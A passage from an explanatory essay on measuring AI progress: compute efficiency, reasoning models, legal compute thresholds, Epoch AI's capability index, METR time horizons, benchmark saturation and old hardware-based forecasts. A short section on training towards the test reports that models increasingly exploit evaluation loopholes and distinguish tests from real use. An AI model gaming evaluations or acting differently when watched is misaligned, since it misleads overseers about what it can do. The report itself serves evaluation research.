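| Other changes, with the same gain at every scale | 2.6 |

The first two gains depend on scale, and they account for 88 per cent of the total when measured in doublings. For developers who kept up with the growth in computing, the total gain was a factor of 2.1 a year. For someone who stayed at 10^16 FLOP throughout, it was perhaps a factor of 20 over the whole period, or about 31 per cent a year, which is slower than hardware improved.

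Scale also makes the measured rate of progress depend on which model is used for comparison. Suppose developers invent nothing new but train transformers with 4.1 times as much computing each year, the historical trend. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the transformers' advantage over LSTMs would still grow by about 63 per cent a year. Their advantage over a slightly simpler transformer would stay at a constant factor of 2, so that comparison would show no progress. The 63 per cent rate would therefore not measure how fast today's methods are improving.

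These results come from models with at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations and sensitive to small errors in the slopes. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, and better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The 22,000 figure is still 6.5 times the total, and better training data, among other things, could explain the difference. But the gap between transformers and LSTMs clearly widened within the range of the experiments, so one multiplier cannot describe software progress for every developer.

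### Longer reasoning from the same model

A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 4 × 10^13 operations for a 200-token answer, at two operations per parameter for each token. If the model first writes 20,000 tokens of working, the answer takes about a hundred times as much inference compute, while the training compute stays the same.

Writing out intermediate steps helps a model because each new token can depend on all the earlier ones. A model that has to answer immediately must do even a long calculation in a single pass through its layers. If it writes down intermediate results, it can use them in later steps, try a different approach when one fails, and sometimes detect a mistake.

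Another method is to let the model try repeatedly. Suppose each attempt at a proof succeeds 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and a program can check the result. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 per cent. Without a reliable checker the benefit is smaller, because someone still has to pick out the correct attempt.

Developers need extra training compute to make a model reason well, but users can then choose how long it works. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that longer reasoning had brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. They also concluded that techniques applied after initial training account for a growing part of recent improvements, although more compute for initial training still helps.

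Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. On Epoch AI's capability index, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. These faster gains probably help explain why efficiency estimates based on benchmark scores are higher than those based on how well models predict text.

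The price of reaching any given benchmark score has fallen rapidly, but *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running models on its benchmarks had stayed level or risen, because newer models were larger or reasoned for longer. A forecast of performance must therefore specify how much computing the user will pay for.

### GPT-4.5 against the reasoning models

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model so far, which answered without reasoning at length first. The table compares it with three OpenAI reasoning models, using Ho and colleagues' capability estimates for each model's "high" setting. The last column shows how much more training compute GPT-4.5 would have needed to match each model's score with its methods unchanged, based on their average k of 0.168.

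| Model | Released | Capability estimate | Equivalent increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.09 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | 3-fold |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 | 12-fold |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 28-fold |

OpenAI has not published the training compute of any of these models, but Epoch AI judged in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less than GPT-4.5. If so, ranking the two by training compute would put them in the wrong order, and better methods and longer reasoning account for all of GPT-5's 0.56 lead in capability. The leading models usually gain about that much in a year.

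The 28-fold figure is rough and could be anywhere from 16 to about 100, depending on which Llama family's value of k is used. The ranking is more certain, and even o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper reasoning model, scored 2.29.

The comparison does not show that the computing used to train GPT-4.5 was wasted. The benchmarks behind the estimates give more weight to mathematics and reasoning, where working through a problem helps most, and a larger model would probably do better than a smaller one on a test of obscure facts. OpenAI could also have trained GPT-4.5 to reason. A fair test of training compute would compare a large and a small model with the same reasoning training and the same time to answer.

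### Training compute in law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The 170,000 chips in the earlier example would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 41 hours.

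Training compute has practical advantages as a legal test. A developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model whose abilities could be tested. A high threshold also exempts small firms and most academic researchers. Barnett adds that training a model is easier to control than its use. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it.

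Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, objected to such rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relation between computing and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Small models often outperform older, much larger ones, and developers can add abilities after training with better data, tools or more computing at run time. A count of training operations captures little of this. Hooker recommended thresholds that change with the field, combined with other measures of risk. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, released a year later, fit this argument well.

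In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that training compute should serve only as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination, and should not by itself decide what a developer has to do. Such a filter has to catch both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, but it does not have to rank them correctly. The AI Act partly follows this approach, since a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold or change it.

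This defense works for the largest models but less well for those that follow. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer can match a 10^25 FLOP model with a tenth of the compute after 2.1 years. If it improves 60-fold a year, this takes less than seven months. A fixed threshold therefore misses new models as capable as those it was meant to catch. It also covers more and more models, because the training compute of leading models has been growing fivefold a year.

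How much this matters depends on which abilities are dangerous. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a case where leading models become able to help novices develop biological weapons, and software improves so fast that novices can soon afford to train such models themselves. Barnett expects regulators would have to keep lowering a computing threshold, and that limits on computing would fail altogether if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Regulators might also have to monitor how models are used if models reason for longer, although the largest amounts of reasoning may only be practical in big data centers that governments could already be watching.

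The AI Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025. Under its timetable, the Commission could impose fines from 2 August 2026. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and counts the computing used for later modifications of a model. A 2023 US executive order set a similar reporting threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

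### Software progress may itself depend on computing

Software progress depends partly on the supply of chips, because researchers find better methods largely by experiment. They train a model with a new technique, compare it with one trained the old way, and usually discard the idea. If a company has enough chips for a hundred such tests a month, hiring more researchers may improve the choice of tests but won't let it run more of them. Software progress might therefore slow if the supply of chips stopped growing, even though splitting progress into hardware and software suggests it would continue at the same rate.

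Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses two main obstacles to rapid progress on a fixed stock of chips. The chips limit how many experiments can be run, and training each new generation of models could take months. The paper argues that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If a test needs a third as much computing as it did a year ago, the same chips can run three times as many tests.

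That reply works best if small experiments show which methods will succeed in large models. The comparison of LSTMs and transformers gives some reason to doubt that they do. Small tests showed that transformers were better but greatly understated by how much. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could even look harmful at small scale and still help at large scale, in which case researchers who could run only small tests would reject it.

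Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is zero, a company needs the two in fixed proportions, as a delivery firm needs a driver for each van. If it is above 1, the company can make up for a shortage of one by using enough of the other. According to Tadepalli, their estimate was 2.58 when they counted all research computing, but −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero, when they counted experiments at the scale of the leading models.

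The two results have opposite implications, and which one applies depends on how large an experiment must be to be informative. Company budgets suggest that experiments matter a great deal. Tadepalli cites an estimate that computing makes up about two-thirds of AI companies' research spending. But computing and research staff grew together over the period covered by the efficiency estimates, so nobody has observed how fast software improves when only the number of researchers rises. If useful experiments have to be as large as the leading models, a slower supply of chips would also slow software progress, however many human or AI researchers were working on it.

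## Measuring capability from performance

GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 although it probably took less computation to train. People learned this by giving both models the same tests, and couldn't have learned it by counting chips or operations. But a single benchmark is only informative for a short time, because every model scores near zero at first and every leading model scores near 100% a few years later. To track progress for longer, researchers either combine many benchmarks or look for a unit that applies to both easy and hard tasks.

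### Stitching benchmarks together

Epoch AI's capability index combines benchmarks. The equation behind it, from Ho and colleagues, predicts a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's estimated capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Scores rise fastest around that point and flatten near 0 and 100 per cent.

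On WinoGrande, a test in which a model chooses which of two nouns completes a sentence, the slope α is 1 and the difficulty D is 0. GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, so its predicted score is 1/(1 + exp(−1.60)), or 83 per cent. OpenAI reported 87.5 per cent when it released the model. GPT-5 has an estimated capability of 2.65 and a predicted score of 93 per cent, only 10 points higher. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 2, the same increase in capability would raise the score from 14 to 57 per cent.

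None of these numbers is known in advance, so Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the values of C, D and α that brought the predictions closest to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The scores cover less than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, but the method works because the pairs overlap. If an old model and a newer one have both taken an easy test, and the newer one and the latest have both taken a hard test, the method can place the old and latest models on the same scale even if they have no test in common.

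The equation contains no dates or training compute, so it doesn't force capability to grow in any particular way. Even so, the estimates for the leading models rose in a fairly straight line, by 0.55 a year (95 per cent range 0.45 to 0.67).

### Why "twice as capable" has no meaning on the index

Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change any predicted score, because C − D stays the same. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties and halving all the slopes doesn't change the scores either. All these versions fit the data equally well, so Ho and colleagues simply fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The table shows how other choices affect the results for three OpenAI models.

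| Version of the scale | GPT-4 | o1-mini | GPT-5 | GPT-5 divided by GPT-4 | o1-mini's gain over GPT-4 as a share of GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.60 | 2.16 | 2.65 | 1.66 | 0.53 |
| Add 10 | 11.60 | 12.16 | 12.65 | 1.09 | 0.53 |
| Subtract 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 1.15 | 11.5 | 0.53 |
| Double | 3.20 | 4.32 | 5.30 | 1.66 | 0.53 |

GPT-5 can be 9 per cent "more capable" than GPT-4 or more than eleven times as capable, depending on where one puts the index's zero. The last column is the same wherever the zero is. The index is therefore an interval scale, like degrees Celsius, and it supports the statement that o1-mini was about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

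The version Epoch AI maintains sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166. Its lead over GPT-5 is four-fifths as large as GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its score doesn't make it 11 per cent more capable than GPT-5.

Even comparisons of differences depend on the choice of σ. Replacing every C with exp(C) and changing the formula to match would give exactly the same predictions, but recent gains would look much larger than early ones. Ho and colleagues chose σ because it makes scores rise roughly in proportion to capability in the middle of the range, which is a sensible convention rather than a finding about the models.

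The convention matters for claims that progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues found that the yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 around April 2024, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for an acceleration. When they tested the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38 per cent of the time on average. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later found that Anthropic's progress on the index since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

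### Task length as a unit

METR's time horizon measures capability in human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with complete instructions and a program that checks the result. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the length is two hours.

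An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success, p, to the task's length in minutes, t. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, with simpler letters, the curve is

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b log2 t.

Each doubling of the task's length lowers the left side of the equation, the log odds of success, by b. For a hypothetical model with a = 4.2 and b = 0.6, a 50 per cent chance of success means even odds and log odds of 0, so log2 t is 7 and the horizon is 128 minutes. For an 80 per cent chance, the log odds are log 4, or 1.39, and the horizon is 26 minutes. Someone who needs reliable results would therefore have to give this model tasks about a fifth as long.

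An agent is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it works for two hours. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so the horizon does not imply even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

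The people METR times are also new to the problem. An employee who already knew the code would often finish sooner, so METR thinks its task lengths probably overstate how long an expert would take.

A model that doubles its horizon has not necessarily doubled in capability, even though minutes form a ratio scale, and two doublings may not represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and estimated how hard each task is for an AI separately from how long it takes a person. Difficulty rose steadily with length for tasks shorter than 2 minutes or longer than 30, but hardly rose between those lengths. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

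Nguyen and Fithian's curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's did. It changes the horizons most for models in the 2-to-30-minute range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall exponential growth.

### The latest horizons

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | about 5 hours |
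| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

According to METR (2026), the longest horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, which is 3.6-fold growth a year. It has grown faster since. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Within two months Opus 4.6 had reached about half the predicted 24 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

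The last row comes from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that puts the current doubling time at 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold a year. METR used a new set of tasks for the update, which could explain part of the jump from 12 hours to a week.

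METR needed new tasks because the models it tested had become almost too capable for the old ones to measure. In January it had enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. But METR had human timings for only 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others. The 95 per cent range for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Results for recent models were also more sensitive to small technical choices. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 per cent, while those of older models changed less.

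The growth rate is much more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human timings, which METR treats as exact. An error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 per cent, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. If every human timing were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, and the ratio between this year's and last year's would stay the same. An error that varies with task length would change that ratio. METR may have hired better people for its harder tasks, for example, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

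### From index points to hours

Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's horizons and found that a simple formula connects them:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58).

The formula predicts a horizon of 3.8 minutes for GPT-4, close to the measured 4, and 181 minutes for GPT-5, for which METR measured 137. It was fitted to about 60 per cent of the models that had both measurements, and had an R² of 0.85 on the others. Single benchmarks predicted the horizons less well, with a median R² of 0.62.

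The formula converts a steady gain on the index into exponential growth of the horizon, just as a steady gain in chess rating produces exponential growth in the odds of winning. A yearly gain of 0.55 multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, which is a doubling every four months. (The paper's main text gives five months, but the calculation in its footnote gives four.) The range for the yearly gain, 0.45 to 0.67, means the horizon grows by a factor of between 5 and 12 a year.

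Both measures rose steeply over the same years, so an R² of 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds. Both are also biased towards tasks that a program can score. Their agreement is good evidence that the index and the horizon rank models in nearly the same order, but both could mismeasure how useful the models are.

### A weighted average and a definition of AGI

Artificial Analysis uses a simpler measure, the Intelligence Index, which is a weighted average of benchmark scores. The version it introduced in January 2026 gave equal weight to work as an agent, coding, scientific reasoning and general abilities. In *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, from November 2026, Artificial Analysis gives that Anthropic model a score of 65. *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, from the same month, reports that Meta's Muse Wonder scores 44 and that Muse Ember scores 36 at about a fiftieth of the cost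 per task.

A weighted average of benchmark scores is easier to check than Epoch AI's index, because it needs only a calculator. But a point gained on an easy benchmark raises the average as much as a point gained on a hard one with the same weight. Once all the leading models score near the maximum on a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes them, and replacing it makes new averages incomparable with old ones. Epoch AI's method estimates the difficulty of each benchmark, so it can add one without starting a new series.

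*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They started from a psychological theory of human intelligence instead of available benchmarks, took ten broad abilities from it, and gave each a weight of 10 per cent.

| Component (maximum 10 each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
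|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

General knowledge includes common sense, science, history and culture, and is close to what this field usually calls factual knowledge. It was GPT-4's best component, but it accounted for only 1 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4. Speed, which is how fast a system does simple tasks such as reading a passage or comparing two pictures, accounted for none. These two components alone would have shown almost no progress between 2023 and 2025.

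The total is the sum of ten component scores. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 per cent while being unable to form lasting memories. Multiplying the scores instead, on the view that a mind needs all ten components, would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero.

### When the weights decide the ranking

Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, calculated Epoch AI's index separately for different kinds of benchmark.

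| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering only | 164 | 167 |

Astra leads overall, helped by a record 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 leads in software engineering. Suppose a company takes a weighted average of the overall and software engineering scores, with a weight of w on software engineering. Astra then scores 166 − 2w and Fable 5.1 scores 164 + 3w, so Fable 5.1 leads if w is more than 0.4. Both rankings are correct, and the company has to decide which one suits its work.

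Epoch AI's index has no explicit weights, but the choice of benchmarks weights them implicitly. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count double, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

Two points is also a small lead, equal to less than two months of recent progress. Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring What Matters* (2025) and found that only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models. Without such a test, a lead this small is hard to tell from luck.

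A single number must hide some differences of this kind. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, who found that two numbers account for most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first is close to the index. Burnham named the second "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models tend to be strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. Bengio and colleagues describe a broader unevenness, in which leading systems answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture.

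The index's single number predicts most scores quite well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, Ho and colleagues' predictions have an average R² of 0.81. That is enough to compare models released two years apart, because the newer one will usually be better at nearly everything, but not enough to choose between competing models released within a few months of each other.

### Saturation

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI intended to last. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6 per cent of a revised version, including the last problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

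A saturated benchmark can still show that a model is good, but not how good. In the index's equation, going from 97.6 to 98.8 per cent takes as much extra capability as going from 50 to 67 per cent. So near the top, one badly worded question can change a capability estimate as much as a sizable improvement in score in the middle of the range.

Researchers can replace an old benchmark with a harder one, and the index is designed to put both on the same scale. But the replacement is least informative when it is new. If nearly every model scores close to zero, the results show only that the benchmark is hard. Ho and colleagues also suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

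Cost makes long time horizons hard to measure. METR would have to pay for 160 hours of skilled work to time four people on a 40-hour task, and this would add only one point to the graph. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the tasks would have to be about ten times as long a year later.

### Training towards the test

Benchmarks influence what developers train their models on. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt compared older and newer language models that had used similar amounts of training compute. The newer models scored higher on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but their advantage largely disappeared when the researchers gave all the models the same extra training on that type of question. Much of the advantage had therefore come from better preparation for the test rather than better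 methods.

The time horizon has a particular weakness here because it depends on only a few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a model can raise its horizon considerably by getting some of the longest tasks right through luck or overfitting (training that fits those tasks too closely to help with others).

Models can also cheat during a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often exploit loopholes in evaluations and distinguish a test from real use. METR keeps many of its tasks private and has people review suspicious runs before counting them as successes.

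Practice can also improve the capability being measured. A model that has trained on thousands of programming problems may score higher because it has become better at programming, which is what a programmer wants from it. But it is hard to know how far the improvement carries over to work that nobody can turn into practice problems because no program can check the answer.

METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

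### From benchmarks to work

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents complete tasks in its own research without help. In October, they completed an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The October rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

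These figures imply a 50 per cent horizon of roughly two to four hours at work, whereas METR's tests put GPT-6 Astra's at about a week, some 10 to 20 times as long. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found an even larger gap at 80 per cent success. He used the index to infer what horizons METR's method would give for the models in use at OpenAI and Google. The results were 33 times the horizon of about 12 minutes that OpenAI observed internally, and 41 times Google's.

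Several things could widen the gap without making the benchmark wrong. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so a job that takes one of them two hours might take METR's contractors a day. Naam also discusses the criticism that some tasks may be impossible. If a fifth of the tasks of every length were impossible, no system could have an 80 per cent horizon, however capable. Impossible tasks would affect the 50 per cent horizon less. Finally, Naam infers the horizons from the index instead of measuring them, and applies the formula to models far stronger than those used to derive it.

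But the gap is too large to dismiss, and METR had already seen signs of it. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their success rates fell substantially when people judged the whole work instead of relying on automatic tests, which can pass code that a colleague would reject.

Naam also argues that AI is improving much more slowly at work than on benchmarks, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew little between June and October. Growth appears faster at the 50 per cent level. With a slope of 0.6, as in the earlier example, a rise from 23 to 46 per cent in seven months means that the horizon grew by a factor of 3.4. It therefore doubled about every four months, which is close to METR's trend. The slope for OpenAI's tasks could be quite different, and researchers probably hand over harder jobs as they come to trust the agents, which would hide some of the progress. For now,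 there is much better evidence that benchmarks overstate how well AI performs at work than that they overstate how fast it is improving there.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes how Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own office. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its capability index.

A model that is less capable than an employee can still make that employee much faster, but neither a benchmark score nor the model's rate of unaided success measures how much. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that measures this directly. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach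 the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the experiment compared two models, it did not measure how much either one helps compared with working alone. A script's speed is also easy to measure, and the benefit might be smaller on a project where people first have to agree on what counts as a good result.

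## How forecasts based on hardware turned out

Long before researchers could time AI systems on real tasks, Moravec and Kurzweil forecast when machines would match people. They estimated how much computing a human mind needs and when that much would become cheap. Ajeya Cotra built a more elaborate forecast on the same idea in 2020. Such forecasts can be wrong about the hardware trend, how much computing the mind needs, or whether ability follows once the computing exists. A forecaster may therefore be right about hardware and wrong about AI, or the reverse.

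### Moravec's retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it unusually well, and robot vision programs did a similar job. Moravec estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points about ten times a second, and that a program needed about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina would therefore take 10^6 × 10 × 100, or 10^9, instructions a second, which is 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec scaled this up to 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second, for the whole brain.

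Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so its special chips were equivalent to a computer with about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the whole brain. Moravec thought Kasparov might well be able to apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so the close match of 1997 seemed to support the estimate.

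Later software removed most of that support. Hippke estimates that Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1997 desktop computer. Moravec estimated that the machines available to individual AI projects in 1998 ran at about 500 MIPS, roughly one six-thousandth of his figure for Deep Blue. The computing needed to play like Kasparov depended heavily on the program, so it was weak evidence of how much computing Kasparov's brain did.

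Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*, had used a lower estimate of the brain's computing speed, 10^13 operations a second. By 1998 he had raised it tenfold, but his forecast dates hardly changed because he also thought computers were improving faster. He put their doubling time after the Second World War at two years, falling to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s.

| Year of forecast | Computing for a human mind (per second) | Machine | Predicted | Reached |
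|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million supercomputer | before 2010 | 2008 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | $1,000 personal computer | by 2030 | by 2025 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | home computer | before 2030 | 2025, with a $2,000 graphics card |

The date in the first row comes from *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021). The other two are based on NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers that went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999. Its rated speed is about 105 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, or just over 100 million MIPS if one operation counts as one instruction. Using this figure favors Moravec, because the card's thousands of small processors mostly have to do the same operation at the same time, and a home computer's main processor is still far slower. Even so, these are very good forecasts for hardware 27 and 37 years ahead.

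Moravec's predictions about AI itself are harder to determine. Yudkowsky's essay includes a dialogue in which an imaginary Moravec expects human-level AI around 2010. In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called this uncharitable and read the book as predicting major effects between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. The essayist gwern added that Moravec thought researchers needed cheap hardware before they could start, so the software would come later. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo found a prediction in the book that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038. In 1998 Moravec expected machines to match even the hardest human skills within about half a century.

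Of these dates, only the one in Yudkowsky's dialogue has passed. But the supercomputers of 2008 already had the computing power Moravec thought a mind required, and nobody had a program that could use it to think like a person, so if his estimate of the brain was right, the missing part was software.

### Speed or knowledge

Moravec argued that AI had progressed slowly because its researchers lacked sufficiently powerful hardware. Computers in general became about 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers moved to cheaper and cheaper machines, so a typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS throughout.

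Hanson objected in March 1998 that if the typical researcher's computer sets the pace of AI progress, one could speed it up by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. Moravec answered that giving everyone's equipment to 1 per cent of AI laboratories would have put those laboratories about seven years ahead, but that the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90 per cent.

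Hanson also pointed out that Moravec's examples of steady progress, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many researchers had avoided because computing power limited progress there. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and faster computers might not help with those. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of both computing and accumulated knowledge.

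Language models have since given each view some support. They became useful by acquiring a lot of knowledge, as Hanson's researchers expected, but they learned it from text using huge amounts of computing, while Cyc's staff were still writing assertions by hand. More computing helped overcome the shortage of knowledge only after researchers had found methods for using computing to acquire knowledge.

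### Kurzweil's curve

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil estimated that 10^16 calculations a second would be enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to that book, gives a much higher figure for simulating the details of every neuron and connection:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections each × 10^2 signals a second × 10^3 calculations per signal = 10^19.

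Kurzweil based his dates on the lower figure, which equals the product of the first three factors. He then fitted a curve to the price of computing in the twentieth century. With S as the number of calculations a second that $1,000 buys, it is

log10 S = 6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00.

The formula gives −5 for 1900, or one calculation every 28 hours, and 9.4 for 2000, or about 2.5 billion calculations a second. It gives 16.0 for 2023 and 17.0 for 2026. Kurzweil therefore expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and that of the whole human race around 2049.

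The table compares the curve's value for 2026 with NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra. NVIDIA does not publish a price for the chip, so the calculation uses an assumed price of $50,000.

| Number format | Operations a second per $1,000 | How far below Kurzweil's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 2.6 × 10^10 | 4 million times |
| 32-bit | 1.6 × 10^12 | 70,000 times |
| 16-bit | 5 × 10^13 | 2,200 times |
| 8-bit | 10^14 | 1,100 times |
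| 4-bit | 3 × 10^14 | 370 times |

Kurzweil did not say how precise the calculations had to be. Neurons are noisy, so the shorter number formats may be the fairer comparison. Even if the chip cost only $10,000, it would be more than 70 times below the curve at 4 bits. Graphics cards provide more computation per dollar, but at its launch price the RTX 5090 was about 130 times below the 2026 figure at 4 bits and 2,000 times below it at 32 bits. Adjusting for inflation since 2005 would narrow these gaps by less than a factor of two.

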